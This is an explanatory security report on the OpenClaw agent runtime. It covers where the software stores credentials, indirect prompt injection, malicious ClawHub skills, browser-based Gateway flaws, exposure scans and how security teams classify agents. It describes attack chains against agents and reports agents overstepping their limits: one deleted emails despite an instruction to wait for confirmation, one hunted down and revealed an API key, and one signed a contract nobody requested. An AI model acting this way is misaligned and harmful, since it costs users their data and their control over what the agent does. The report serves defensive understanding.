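# Isolating and classifying autonomous AI agent software on workplace computers

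## What autonomous agent software does on a computer and which credentials it keeps

Autonomous agent software connects a large language model to a computer so that the model can carry out tasks there. The model usually runs on the servers of a company such as Anthropic or OpenAI. The user installs an agent runtime, which sends the model its instructions and carries out the actions the model chooses. These actions can involve files, commands, accounts and the network. The runtime can work for hours without supervision, start tasks on a schedule and keep its logins from one task to the next. An assistant needs these abilities to be useful, but they also lead security teams to disagree about which computers should run it. In February 2026, Microsoft advised organisations to keep one such runtime, OpenClaw, off standard workstations, where people do their daily work with their own accounts,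 files and saved logins.

OpenClaw is the running example here. It is free and open-source, and its developers publicly document how it works. *Defensible Design for OpenClaw* (Li, Li and Li, 2026) lists thirty other projects of the same kind.

Peter Steinberger, an Austrian programmer, published the first version of OpenClaw in November 2025 under the name Warelay. By January 2026 he was calling it Clawdbot. In the last days of that month it became Moltbot and, three days later, OpenClaw. The change to Moltbot followed a request from Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *What CISOs Should Know (And Do) About OpenClaw*. Palo Alto Networks' *OpenClaw (formerly Moltbot, Clawdbot) May Signal the Next AI Security Crisis* (2026) reported that the software had more than 85,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub after about a week. By 2 March it had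 247,000. Stars are bookmarks, so these figures measure interest rather than installations. In mid-February Steinberger announced that he was joining OpenAI and planned to transfer the project to an independent foundation, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) noted on his weblog. The OpenClaw Foundation released version 2.0 on 30 August 2026, and OpenClaw's developers credit 933 contributors with work on it.

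### The agent loop

OpenClaw's central process, which its developers call the Gateway, keeps running in the background, receives messages from chat services such as WhatsApp, Telegram and Slack, and starts scheduled tasks. freeCodeCamp's *How to Build and Secure a Personal AI Agent with OpenClaw* therefore lists a machine that stays on among the prerequisites, and suggests a small rented server or an old desktop for anything beyond testing.

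The developers' announcement of version 2.0 contains a convenient example. A user's brother asks by text message which iPad the user bought for their father. The user tells the agent to find out and answer him. Following the sequence in OpenClaw's *Agent loop*, the runtime handles this roughly as follows:

1. The Gateway receives the message and matches it to a session, which is a saved conversation. Each session runs one task at a time, so that two runs cannot scramble the same history.
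2. The runtime assembles the context, meaning all the text the model will see: a base prompt, information about the available skills, saved instruction files, the earlier conversation and the new message.
3. The runtime sends the context to the model. The model returns either a reply for the user or a request to use a tool, in this case a search of the mailbox for the receipt.
4. The runtime executes the search and returns the result to the model, which can then request another tool. Here it would ask for a message to the brother. Steps 3 and 4 repeat until the model has no further requests.
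5. The runtime delivers the final reply and writes the exchange to disk, where the next run will find it.

The model only produces text. The runtime carries out every action on the computer or on an account in step 4, and no step requires a person. By default, the runtime aborts a run after 48 hours. When a conversation grows too long for the model, the runtime replaces older parts with a summary and continues. An operator who wants a check inside the loop has to install a plugin that can inspect each tool request and block it before execution.

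### What stays on the disk

OpenClaw keeps nearly all of its state in one hidden folder in the user's home directory, `~/.openclaw`. OpenClaw's *Secrets, storage, and logs* advises assuming that anything in that folder may contain secrets or private data. The table draws on that page and on OpenClaw's *Agent workspace*, which covers the files that shape the agent's behaviour.

| Item | Default place | Contents | After a restart |
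|---|---|---|---|
| Configuration | `openclaw.json` | Model settings, lists of permitted senders, sometimes tokens | The runtime reads it again |
| Credentials | `credentials` folder and two database files | Logins for chat services, model providers and connected tools | They work until they expire or someone revokes them |
| Transcripts | A database file for each agent | Private messages, command output, file contents, pasted passwords | Conversations can continue |
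| Saved instructions and memory | `workspace` folder | Operating rules, persona, facts about the user, daily notes | The main instruction files load at the start of every session |
| Scheduled tasks | Shared database file | Task definitions, current state, history of runs | They resume once the Gateway is running |
| Skills | `skills` folders | Added instructions and code | They remain available |

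Everything in the table survives a restart, so rebooting a suspect machine or killing the process removes nothing that an attacker has written into the saved instructions, the schedule or the skills. A restart does interrupt any run in progress. According to OpenClaw's *How automations work*, the Gateway records an interrupted scheduled run as a failure, and it repeats a one-off task only if its records prove that delivery of the result had not begun. It cannot undo what the run had already done outside the machine. On startup, the scheduler gives overdue agent tasks new times instead of running them all at once.

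Some of the data leaves the computer. The runtime sends the context to the model provider with each request, unless the user runs a model on their own hardware. The chat services also keep their own copies of messages.

### The credentials

A persistent credential is a token, key or password that stays valid and available to the agent between tasks. OpenClaw holds a key or login for the model provider and credentials for each chat service (a linked-device session for WhatsApp, a bot token for Telegram or Discord, and tokens for Slack). For tools that connect through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for linking models to outside services, it stores both access tokens and refresh tokens. Refresh tokens are more useful to a thief because they can obtain new access tokens after the old ones expire.

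Version 2.0 made it easier to give the agent existing credentials. The developers write that first-time setup now starts from whatever is on the computer, including ChatGPT or Claude subscriptions and API keys (secret strings that identify a program to a service). This saves a new user several steps, but on a work laptop the agent's first credentials may be ones that the owner obtained for something else.

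OpenClaw has two protections for secrets on disk, but neither reliably keeps them from the agent itself. The recommended file permissions let only the owner's account read the folder. This stops other people who share the computer, but not the agent, which normally runs under the owner's account. An operator can also replace a secret in the configuration with a reference to a secret held elsewhere. OpenClaw's developers caution that these references do not isolate the process, because the agent can still use its ordinary file or shell tools to open any plaintext copy left where it can read it. OpenClaw always redacts logs and transcripts, but its developers warn that transcripts can still include secrets that a user pasted into a conversation.

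### Skills and ClawHub

A skill is a folder of written instructions, often with scripts, that extends what an agent can do. One skill might explain how to query a company's sales system and supply the code for the query. Users can write their own skills, and a skill in the workspace takes precedence over any other with the same name. Many people download skills from ClawHub, the project's public registry. According to OpenClaw's *ClawHub* (2026), the registry stores each bundle of files that a user uploads, assigns it a version number and indexes it for search.

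Installing a skill is close to installing a program, and Microsoft describes it as installing privileged code. A skill is harder to review than an ordinary program because its scripts run on the computer while its written instructions go to the model, so a reviewer has to judge both. TechRadar's *What are OpenClaw Skills?* reports that OpenClaw tells users in its documentation to treat third-party skills as untrusted code and to read them before enabling them. ClawHub later added automatic scanning, which Unit 42, the threat-research group of Palo Alto Networks, attributes to findings of malicious skills published in February 2026.

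### Whose rights the agent has

An operating system grants a program its rights mainly according to the account that started it. If an accountant starts a spreadsheet program, it can open the accountant's files, and so can an agent runtime that the accountant starts. OpenClaw's file tools begin in the workspace folder, but *Where things live on disk* explains that the agent can reach other places on the machine by giving a full file path, unless the operator has enabled a sandbox. A sandbox limits which files, processes and network addresses a program can reach. By default, the agent can also run shell commands on the host with no approval prompt. OpenClaw's *Security trust model* presents this as an intentional choice for a machine with a single trusted operator.

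Microsoft says that OpenClaw works within the access its user grants, which fits the documentation better than Palo Alto Networks' overstated claim that the software needs passwords, browser cookies and all files on the system to function as designed. The developers themselves advise companies to give a shared agent its own machine and accounts and to keep it out of personal browser profiles. On an ordinary laptop with default settings, though, the distinction matters less, because the user's account already reaches most of what Palo Alto Networks lists.

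Anyone who can message an agent with tools can direct those tools, and so use the agent's rights, whatever rights that person has elsewhere. OpenClaw's *Security* describes defaults that narrow this group. On a normal installation, the Gateway accepts connections only from the same machine, and most chat channels answer an unknown sender with a pairing code instead of processing the message. These settings control who may give the agent orders, but not what it reads while carrying them out.

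### Chatbots, scripts and supervised assistants

SiliconANGLE's *OpenClaw just gave everyone version 2.0 and it comes with major updates* (2026) contrasts OpenClaw, which executes tasks, with a chatbot in a browser tab, which answers questions. An agent's mistakes can therefore do more harm than a chatbot's, even when no attacker is involved. Li and colleagues point out that a text-only system that misunderstands a request returns a poor answer, while an agent that makes the same mistake may delete data or send messages with the user's privileges.

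Agent software resembles scripted automation such as a nightly backup script, which also runs unattended and holds stored credentials. But a programmer fixes a script's steps in advance, and a reviewer can read them before it runs. An agent's model generates its steps during the run, based on whatever text is in the context at that moment, so a reviewer can learn little from the agent's program code about what it will do.

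A coding assistant that works only while a developer watches may have exactly the same rights on the machine as OpenClaw, since both can edit files and run commands under the user's account. The difference is that the developer accepts or refuses the commands the assistant proposes and ends the session by closing the window. This difference depends more on configuration than on the product. A coding assistant that runs on a schedule with its approval prompts turned off is an autonomous agent, while turning approvals on in OpenClaw makes it somewhat more like a supervised assistant.

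### Indirect prompt injection and the lethal trifecta

Indirect prompt injection means hiding instructions in content that an agent will read, so that the model follows them as if its user had given them. The attacker needs no login and no access to the computer. A sentence in white text on a web page, or in the footer of an email, is enough if the agent opens that page or email. The weakness comes from step 2 of the loop, where the user's request and the attacker's email both reach the model as text in one context. The model has no dependable way to tell which of them it should obey.

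OpenClaw's developers do not claim to have solved prompt injection. In their trust model, they assume that someone can manipulate the AI model, and they ask operators to limit the damage. If a report demonstrates only a prompt injection that does not bypass a policy, a login or a sandbox, they close it as not a vulnerability. That is a defensible way to sort bug reports, but it means that whoever decides where the agent runs and what it can reach must still limit the damage.

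In 2025, Willison named the most common test for that decision the "lethal trifecta". As Palo Alto Networks summarises it, an agent is open to attack when it combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. With all three, a hidden instruction can make the agent fetch private data and send it out. Removing any one prevents this kind of theft, because the agent then has no private data to take, no hostile text to follow or no way to send the data out.

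The test is hard to pass even with a modest set-up. OpenClaw's developers give the example of a simple workflow in which an agent watches an inbox for emails from a child's school and sends a Telegram message when homework is due. The inbox is private data, and anyone who knows the address can put text into it. The Telegram message is a form of outside communication. By default, an agent with the messaging tool can also send to other conversations and chat services, which the user might not expect.

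Palo Alto Networks proposes persistent memory as a fourth element. An agent with memory may save an injected instruction, or harmless-looking fragments of one, and act on it days later when the original email is no longer in view, whereas an agent without memory can act on it only during the run in which it reads it. The company bases this argument on the design and reports no test of such an attack. Theft does not require memory as it does the other elements, so the company's own term, "accelerant", is more accurate than "fourth element".

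How long a planted instruction lasts in OpenClaw depends on which file contains it. The documentation recommends that the agent read today's and yesterday's daily notes when a session starts. An instruction planted in those notes therefore drops out of routine reading after two days, although the agent can still find it by searching its memory. An instruction planted in `AGENTS.md`, the file of operating instructions, loads at the start of every session until someone deletes it.

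## How agents on ordinary computers have been compromised or gone wrong

In its February 2026 guidance, Microsoft described a longer attack in which planting an instruction in an agent's saved files is one stage. Microsoft calls the sequence "a plausible compromise chain". It based the scenario on how agent runtimes work and names no organisation that went through all of it. The sequence is still useful for comparing real cases, most of which match only one or two of its steps.

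### Microsoft's poisoned-skill scenario

The chain has five steps:

1. Distribution. An attacker publishes a malicious skill on ClawHub and promotes it in community channels, or waits for people to find it by searching. The skill may pose as a useful tool, but some are openly malicious.
2. Installation. A developer installs the skill because it seems to fit a task. In a permissive set-up, the agent can install it without asking anyone.
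3. Access to state. The attacker goes after the runtime's tokens, cached logins, settings and transcripts, and also its task files and schedule, which shape what the agent does later.
4. Reuse of privileges. With the stolen tokens, the attacker sends requests through the normal interfaces of the victim's online services. Without good logs, these requests look like legitimate automation.
5. Persistence through configuration. The attacker makes lasting changes, such as a new scheduled task, a tool that stays approved, or a new OAuth consent (a standing permission for an application to use an account).

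After step 5, the attacker no longer needs the skill. Deleting the skill does not cancel the scheduled task. Even wiping the computer leaves the OAuth consent in force, because the online service stores it.

Microsoft also describes a variant that doesn't require installing a skill. Some agents check a shared feed on a schedule, for example on Moltbook, a platform where agents post and read messages. An attacker can put instructions in a post and reach every agent that reads the feed, but Microsoft expects the harm to fall on agents with wide access and weak checks on how they use it.

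### Malicious skills on ClawHub

Attackers have carried out the first step many times. In February 2026, the security company Koi Security found 341 malicious skills on ClawHub, about 12% of the registry at the time, according to TechTarget's *The OpenClaw security risks every CISO needs to know*. The skills were disguised as productivity and cryptocurrency tools. Some installed Atomic macOS Stealer, a program that steals passwords and other secrets from Macs, and others let the attacker run commands on the computer remotely. Koi called the campaign ClawHavoc.

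Malicious skills often relied on a simple trick. *Widespread OpenClaw Exploitation by Multiple Threat Groups* (Cheek, 2026) describes skills whose documentation had a "Prerequisites" section with a command for the user to run, which then downloaded the malware. Because the user runs the command in this version, the agent need not do anything wrong. Publishing a skill required only a week-old GitHub account, and nobody reviewed the code. OpenClaw later partnered with VirusTotal, a malware-checking service, to set up scanning on ClawHub.

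Published counts of bad skills differ mainly because researchers counted different things. Koi counted skills it judged malicious and had found 824 by late February, according to *When OpenClaw, Your AI Personal Assistant, Becomes the Backdoor* (Simonovich, 2026). Simonovich attributes 335 of these to ClawHavoc, so the first 341 probably included a few unrelated skills. Oasis Security's *OpenClaw Vulnerability* (2026) mentions "over 1,000 malicious skills" but gives no source or method.

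Simonovich cites a finding by the security company Snyk that 13.4% of 3,984 skills, or about 530, had critical flaws. This figure should not be added to Koi's, because an honest author can leave a critical flaw in a skill through carelessness. Cyera's *The OpenClaw Security Saga* sorts skills by behaviour and counts more than 127 that ask for private keys or passwords and 179 that download unsigned, password-protected programs from GitHub. A skill that handles payments may have a good reason to ask for a payment key, but it is much harder to think of a good reason for the downloads.

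None of these counts measures how many people installed the skills. MITRE (2026), an American non-profit that catalogues attack techniques, reviewed a demonstration in which a researcher exploited weaknesses in an API to make a poisoned skill look trustworthy. The skill reached more than 4,000 downloads within an hour. That is a striking number for step 2, but it comes from a test, and a download does not prove that anyone ran the skill.

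### Two flaws that worked through the browser

By default, the Gateway accepts only local connections, which keeps out strangers on the internet. But the user's web browser runs on the same computer, and in early 2026 researchers reported two flaws that let attackers take advantage of this.

The first is CVE-2026-25253, a publicly catalogued flaw in the Control UI, the web page from which a user manages the agent. Steinberger explained in an advisory quoted by The Hacker News (2026) that the page accepted a Gateway address from a link without checking it, connected to that address automatically and sent the stored access token. A crafted link could therefore send the token to an attacker's server. The attacker could then connect to the victim's Gateway, change its sandbox and tool settings, and run commands. GitLab's *CVE-2026-25253* (2026) adds that installations listening only on the local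 machine were also vulnerable, because the victim's browser opens the connection.

Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, lists the flaw's severity as 8.8 out of 10 and all versions before 2026.1.29 as vulnerable. OpenClaw released that version on 30 January, a few days before details of the flaw became public. According to the University of Toronto's *OpenClaw vulnerability notification*, researchers had shown a full takeover within milliseconds of a click, but there was no confirmed widespread exploitation.

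Oasis Security, which sells access management for AI agents, reported the second flaw on 26 February and named it ClawJacked. Exploiting it required no stolen token. A script on any website could connect to the Gateway on the visitor's computer, because browsers allow this for the type of connection that OpenClaw uses. For local connections, the Gateway set no limit on wrong passwords and approved new devices without asking the user. In the company's laboratory, a script tried hundreds of passwords per second. The proof of concept guessed the password, gained administrator rights and exchanged messages with the agent without the user seeing anything.

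The attack assumes a developer's laptop with a password on the Gateway (The Hacker News, 2026). OpenClaw can also use a long random token, which nobody could guess at that speed, so the danger was greatest for people who had chosen their own password. OpenClaw's developers fixed the flaw within 24 hours, in version 2026.2.25. Oasis Security reports no victims.

Later accounts mixed up the two flaws. Hackread's *ClawJacked Vulnerability in OpenClaw Could Let Websites Hijack AI Agents* gives ClawJacked the number CVE-2026-25253, which belongs to the earlier flaw. Cheek attaches the same number to the ClawHavoc skills, although a skill that the user installs willingly needs no software flaw. A security team that looked up the number would find that version 2026.1.29 was safe, and could leave its machines open to ClawJacked.

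### How many installations the internet can reach

An installation becomes reachable from outside when its owner changes the default setting or puts a relay in front of the Gateway. Cruz explains in *OpenClaw🦞 (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))* that so many people did this because they wanted to use their assistant from anywhere, and the quickest way was to rent a cloud server and open the control page to the internet. OpenClaw required a password or token for such connections, but it accepted the single letter "a". Earlier versions could run without a login, and Cruz still saw new installations of one of them, Moltbot, after the change to OpenClaw.

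Cruz works for Bitsight, a company that rates the security of other organisations. From 27 January to 8 February, he scanned the whole internet every day for OpenClaw on its default port (the numbered channel on which a program listens). He found more than 30,000 distinct instances over the whole period, a total that includes any later switched off. TechTarget reports 679 instances on the first day and 31,674 on the last, a 47-fold increase, but neither figure appears in Cruz's text. The second figure fits his cumulative total, so the number online on 8 February was probably lower. Cruz's daily scans still leave no doubt that use was growing quickly.

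Other companies counted in other ways. Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* searched for the titles of control pages. The search took place the day after the project's final renaming but used its two older names, so it would have missed the newest installations. SecurityScorecard, another rating company, published a report on 9 February, according to SiliconANGLE's *Tens of thousands of OpenClaw systems exposed by misconfigurations and known exploits* (2026). Techzine's *Over 40,000 OpenClaw agents vulnerable* reports that SecurityScorecard counted 28,663 internet addresses with exposed control panels. Constantinescu's *135,000+ OpenClaw AI agents exposed online as misconfiguration fuels takeover risk* (2026) reported that the company's figure had passed 135,000 within days.

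Two counts from March differ even more. At the RSAC 2026 security conference, Etay Maor of Cato Networks ran a live search on Censys and got "almost half a million", according to Claw Times, citing a VentureBeat interview. On 31 March, CyberDesserts' *What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not* (2026) also used Censys and found 63,070. CyberDesserts is a small blog, but it printed its query, which accepted only machines that Censys had identified as running OpenClaw and had scanned within the previous day or so. The smaller number is the better one to use, because Claw Times does not give Maor's query and nobody can check what his search included.

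The latest total, from Bitsight's *Openclaw Products Global Footprint* on 10 June 2026, is about 95,800 observations. This is calculated from the page's count of 36,350 observations in China, which it listed as 37.96% of the total.

| Date in 2026 | Count | Source and method |
|---|---|---|
| 27 January | 679 | Bitsight, in TechTarget: instances on the default port |
| 31 January | 21,639 | Censys: titles of control pages, older names only |
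| 8 February | 31,674 | Bitsight, in TechTarget: apparently all distinct instances since 27 January |
| 9 February | 28,663 | SecurityScorecard, in Techzine: addresses with exposed control panels |
| By 12 February | over 135,000 | SecurityScorecard, in Constantinescu: internet-facing instances |
| 18 February | over 312,000 | Cheek: machines with the default port open, whatever program was using it |
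| 25 February | over 45,000 | Simonovich: search on Shodan, a search engine for connected machines |
| March | almost 500,000 | Maor, in Claw Times: search on Censys, query unknown |
| 31 March | 63,070 | CyberDesserts: search on Censys, published query |
| 10 June | about 95,800 | Bitsight: observations in its continuous scan, total calculated from China's share |

CyberDesserts concludes that exposure fell by about 53% after February, but it compares SecurityScorecard's count of 135,000 with its own March count from Censys. That March count is almost three times Censys' January figure, but this comparison is no more reliable because the queries differ. The published numbers do not form a single series, so they do not show whether exposure rose or fell during the spring.

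These scans also reveal little about office computers. Cruz found that the instances were most often on cloud servers. Bitsight assigns 94% of the instances whose industry it could identify to the technology sector, but warns that hosting companies inflate this share because they own the addresses their customers use. The scans do not detect a work laptop running OpenClaw with its default settings. They list an employee's private cloud server under the hosting company's name, even if the agent on it holds the employer's passwords.

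Some articles describe exposed OpenClaw instances as compromised. A table in Simonovich's article lists more than 30,000 "actively compromised instances" and credits Bitsight, but Cruz had reported exposed instances and wrote that he did not try to access any that were not his own. VPN Central's *Hacking Groups Target OpenClaw AI Framework in Mass Attacks* likewise writes of "over 30,000 compromised setups". SecurityScorecard did link 549 exposed instances to earlier breaches, but Techzine writes that they "correlate" with breach activity, so the machine or its owner may have been breached before OpenClaw was installed.

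Attackers are looking for these machines. Cruz quotes the operators of a honeypot, a decoy machine that records attacks, who saw the first probes within minutes. Some attackers tried prompt injection, while the more skilled ones ignored the model and attacked the Gateway directly. A honeypot described by the SANS Internet Storm Center, a volunteer monitoring service, recorded requests at a much slower rate, with 52 mentioning OpenClaw or other AI tools between 10 March and 13 April.

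### Real break-ins and demonstrations

No organisation appears to have publicly confirmed that an attacker broke into it through an agent on an employee's workstation. Companies often keep breaches quiet, so this is weak evidence that none has happened. Claims about such breaches currently rest on vendors' reports, a criminal's advertisement and experiments.

On 22 February 2026, someone using the name "fluffyduck" offered to sell control of a computer belonging to the chief executive of a small British automation company for $25,000 in cryptocurrency. Simonovich found the listing on BreachForums, a marketplace for stolen data. The package included the company's database, the executive's conversations with the AI assistant OpenClaw, a Telegram bot token and keys to a share-trading account. If the offer was genuine, it shows how much one agent can accumulate about a person and a business.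 But the seller had joined the forum that month and had a reputation score of zero, and Simonovich reports no confirmation from the company. He calls the assistant a backdoor in his title but doesn't explain how the seller got in. The seller may have got in another way and then found the agent's data on the computer.

Hudson Rock, a company that tracks stolen login data, has better evidence for a smaller event. In a case that The Hacker News (2026) reported in February, an infostealer (malware that collects secrets and sends them to its operator) copied a user's OpenClaw files, including the Gateway token, the private key that identifies the user's device, and the agent's memory files. This matches step 3 of Microsoft's chain, although the malware did not target agents specifically. It collected files that looked sensitive, including the `.openclaw` folder. The victim had a Gmail address,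 and Hudson Rock names no employer. The token alone would let a thief connect to the agent from outside only if the Gateway was exposed.

Cheek's report for the security company Flare makes the broadest claim, that several groups carried out "widespread exploitation" within 72 hours of OpenClaw's sudden popularity. It describes stolen API keys and intercepted messages but identifies no victim. Other sources document the malicious skills and the probing well, but Flare's report is the only source for the rest.

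Two real cases involved organisations but, as far as anyone has reported, no agent on a workstation. In the first, a Semafor journalist received an emailed sales pitch from Gaskell, a public-relations agent built on OpenClaw, and asked it questions. According to Claw Times' account of her article, the agent gave her media contact lists, internal emails and logs of its own actions. She did not need to exploit a software flaw, because the agent answered strangers and had access to material they should not see.

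OpenAI confirmed the second case. Mint's *Hackers used Anthropic’s Claude to break into OpenAI* reports that in July 2026, researchers from Hacktron broke into the server of OpenAI's community forum and found sign-in tokens. The tokens also worked on ChatGPT, and some belonged to OpenAI employees. Through an employee's ChatGPT account, the researchers could read files in a private code repository and propose a change to one of them. They then stopped and told OpenAI, which revoked the tokens. This matches step 4 almost exactly, because the researchers used valid tokens and a legitimate interface. The attack happened entirely on online services, so a rule about which computers may run agents would not have prevented it.

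Agents have also disclosed credentials in experiments. In June 2026, researchers at the security company Varonis connected an OpenClaw agent to a simulated mailbox containing invented company data. A single email impersonating a colleague got the agent to hand over cloud credentials, database logins and a customer list. No real data was involved, although the networking company Aviatrix calls the test an "incident" and a "breach". Cruz ran a simpler test on his own installation by asking the agent for his Anthropic API key. The key was not in the configuration file, but when he asked again, the agent searched the machine with shell commands until it found the key, then showed it to him.

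### Summer Yue's inbox

The best-known accident with OpenClaw involved no attacker. Summer Yue is director of alignment at Meta's Superintelligence Lab, where she works on keeping AI systems doing what people intend. In early 2026 she wrote on X that an OpenClaw agent had deleted hundreds of emails from her main inbox, although she had told it to wait for her confirmation before acting. In her account, quoted by TechTarget, she could not stop the agent from her phone and "had to run to my Mac mini like I was defusing a bomb".

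*OpenClaw AI Agent Causes Data Loss and Faces Major Security Breach* (2026), an entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents, describes deleted emails and also reports lost hard-drive data. Its summary is AI-generated, and the "breach" in its title refers to ClawJacked, so the entry adds little to Yue's own account.

Yue's request for confirmation was an instruction that the model could misread or fail to follow, and the runtime did not enforce it. Defences against malicious skills or stolen tokens would not have helped, because every part of the system was using permissions she had granted.

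Cruz notes that many people bought a Mac mini specifically to run OpenClaw, which keeps the agent away from the computer they work on. Whether or not Yue bought hers for that reason, a separate computer could have protected the files on her laptop but not her inbox, because the emails were in an online account that the agent was allowed to change.

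## How security teams classify agent software

Security teams already have separate procedures for malware, for accounts that belong to software and for devices they do not control. When a team finds the AI agent OpenClaw on a laptop, the procedure it follows and the colleagues it involves depend on how it classifies the agent. Security companies, consultants and OpenClaw's developers have proposed at least five classifications.

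### Microsoft's label and the three-part boundary

Microsoft wrote its label, "untrusted code execution with persistent credentials", for companies that were starting to try out agents. The label joins two risks that most companies handle separately. A company can run a program from an unknown author on a disposable test machine with nothing valuable on it. It can give a backup program a lasting password because it knows what the program will do. An agent runtime also has a lasting password, but skills and incoming messages can change what it does.

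A team that adopts the label treats each skill installation as a request to run third-party code and keeps the runtime on an isolated machine with dedicated accounts, largely regardless of OpenClaw's reputation. Microsoft expects any agent that browses the web and installs extensions to encounter malicious input eventually, so it prioritizes containment and recovery rather than relying on prevention alone.

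The label applies to self-hosted runtimes. With a managed assistant, the provider maintains the runtime, and the customer mainly decides which data and services to connect. A company that hosts its own runtime is also responsible for the computer, the add-ons and the saved state. The distinction suits Microsoft, which sells managed assistants, but it does reflect who can change the runtime.

Microsoft divides the security boundary around a running agent into three parts:

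- Identity: the tokens the agent uses for its work, for example in mail, code repositories or cloud administration.
- Execution: the tools with which it can change something, such as files, shell commands, infrastructure or messages.
- Persistence: the ways in which it can keep a change from one run to the next, including tasks, settings and schedules.

None of these is a property of the program file. An ordinary malware scanner compares that file with known threats, and its result applies to every copy. If one employee runs OpenClaw in an empty virtual machine with a test mailbox, and another runs the same release on a finance laptop with access to the payment system, the scan result is the same for both. Yet a successful prompt injection would do little harm in the virtual machine and a great deal on the laptop. A copy can also become more dangerous without any change to its program file,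 if someone connects another account or the agent adds a scheduled task. The team therefore has to inspect the running environment, and inspect it again whenever it changes.

The three parts do not cover what the agent reads. Microsoft covers this separately by advising teams to identify which inputs can influence the agent's tools. It also separates OpenClaw, where code executes, from Moltbook, where instructions spread, because different teams typically own the two problems. Blocking Moltbook to stop hostile posts, or reviewing skills to catch malicious ones, addresses only one of these problems.

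### Unwanted program, privileged account or unmanaged device

Sophos, which sells endpoint protection, classifies OpenClaw as a potentially unwanted application (PUA), a category its products already had. In *The OpenClaw experiment is a warning shot for enterprise AI security*, the company's chief information security officer, McKerchar, says its laboratory created a PUA detection called "OpenClaw AI Assistant". Security companies use the term PUA for programs that are not malicious but that many businesses do not want, such as advertising toolbars. The category fits OpenClaw reasonably well, since the software has a legitimate purpose and a bad safety record. McKerchar points out that even malware has no universally accepted test, so a category that leaves the decision to each customer avoids a dispute over how to define OpenClaw.

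Classifying an agent as a PUA requires the least work from a security team, which can block the program with software it already has. McKerchar thinks most organisations with reasonably mature controls could either block the program or restrict it to a disposable sandbox with no access to sensitive data, the only configuration he considers safe. He also recommends giving staff a list of approved AI tools and a way to propose experiments, because people who only hear "no" tend to work around the policy.

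A detection for one named program does not cover others that behave similarly. *AI Coding Agents Found Triggering Endpoint Security Rules Built to Catch Attackers* (The Hacker News, July 2026) described a week of Sophos's endpoint data. Coding agents such as Claude Code, Cursor and OpenAI Codex had set off rules written to catch human intruders while doing ordinary work, for instance by decrypting browser credentials or writing to the startup folder. A team that classifies software by name would flag OpenClaw but miss these agents, while classifying by behaviour would flag them along with real attackers.

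Matthew Smith, a consultant who works as a part-time security chief for companies, would rather manage OpenClaw than ban it, since he expects employees to adopt it either way. In TechTarget's *OpenClaw security best practices for CISOs*, he recommends treating each installation like a privileged service account. A service account is a login that belongs to a program instead of a person. Companies create privileged ones through a formal request, review them periodically and close them when the program is no longer used. Smith also recommends a written policy on which teams may use OpenClaw, which data it may access and which services it may connect to.

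The agent is "privileged" here because of the mail, documents and tokens it can reach. Smith notes that installing OpenClaw requires no administrator rights. An employee who installs it and connects their own work login therefore creates no separate account for the company to review or close. The label is useful only once someone has given the agent its own account.

Even then, the comparison with a service account has a limit, which OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) illustrates with an agent that is allowed to pay approved invoices. The agent notices that a subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse and tries to renew it so that invoice processing can continue. The supplier and the amount are within its limits, but renewing means signing a contract, which nobody asked it to do. Conventional software would have stopped because its rules did not cover the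 case. OpenAI agrees with Smith that an agent needs an identity separate from any employee's, and adds that permission to use a system does not authorise every action the agent could take there. An annual review of account permissions would not catch the renewal, because the permissions were correct.

In *AI agents are the new unmanaged endpoints*, Ronan Murphy, an executive at the security company Forcepoint, compares agents to the personal smartphones that employees began connecting to company networks in the late 2000s. He writes that security teams had no policy for the phones and noticed them only when they were everywhere. He wants companies to begin with an inventory of agents that records who set up each one and what data it can access. He then recommends access policies that explicitly cover software identities, and controls that respond to what an agent is doing at the time.

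Murphy supports his case with a Rubrik Zero Labs figure of 82 non-human identities for every human user. That figure covers machine identities in general, so it does not measure how many agents companies have. More usefully, he observes that one agent can create several identities, one for each tool, interface or data source it connects to. An inventory of programs would list the agent once and miss most of its access.

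Comparing agents to unknown phones works less well when the agent runs on a company laptop. A security team can keep an unknown phone off the network, but the laptop may be fully managed, with current updates and approved security software, while the agent uses the employee's existing logins. The laptop would pass every check the team designed for unmanaged devices.

### The developers' own label

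OpenClaw's developers call their software a personal assistant with one trusted operator. In May 2026, they assumed on its security page that each Gateway had a single user. By September, they had widened the trust model to "a single operator or a mutually trusting team". Under either version, a security team has to ask who can message the agent and whether those people trust one another. People who do not trust one another should have separate Gateways, ideally under separate operating-system accounts or on separate computers.

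Extending the model from one person to a team can expose users' conversations to their colleagues. By default, an agent with tools that runs outside a sandbox can read and search every session on the Gateway, including other users' transcripts. Administrators can restrict this access and give colleagues different roles, but the developers describe the roles as "collaboration guardrails" and do not claim that they isolate users from each other.

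The model also treats the computer as trusted. Anyone who can change the `~/.openclaw` folder counts as a trusted operator, which in practice includes malware running under the user's account. Microsoft also assumes that someone can manipulate the language model, but it doesn't trust the computer, because the agent may compromise it.

The developers' label suits a person at home better than an employee, because it doesn't account for an employer who did not agree to the agent's use. A person who decides what an agent may access at home usually bears most of the loss if something goes wrong. An employee can be the software's only operator and use it exactly as documented, but still expose mail and customer records that belong to the employer.

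### The Five Eyes guidance of May 2026

Government agencies have concentrated on sorting the ways an agent can cause harm. On 1 May 2026, six cyber security agencies from the Five Eyes countries, an intelligence alliance, published joint guidance, which New Zealand's agency announced in NCSC-NZ's *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services* (2026). The other authors were the Australian Signals Directorate, the American agencies CISA and NSA, and the national cyber security centres of Canada and the United Kingdom. The full text, the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, has five categories of risk, each with an invented scenario:

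- Privilege. A procurement agent has broad access to payments, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a minor tool in its workflow and can then approve payments, while the logs show only a trusted agent at work.
- Design and configuration. A customer-support agent receives its permissions once, at start-up. It keeps relying on them after an attacker has taken over one of its components.
- Behaviour. A malicious insider asks an update agent to install a patch and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it.
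- Structure. Several connected agents pass tasks to one another. One produces false output, and the others accept it as true and act on it.
- Accountability. A group of agents makes a wrong payment, and nobody can work out which agent or design decision caused it.

The categories overlap. The agencies classify the deleted logs as a behaviour risk, but the agent could delete them only because someone had given it write access across the file system. A company can still use the list to check whether it has considered risks other than stolen credentials. The structural risks matter least for one agent on one laptop, because most of them arise from interactions between agents.

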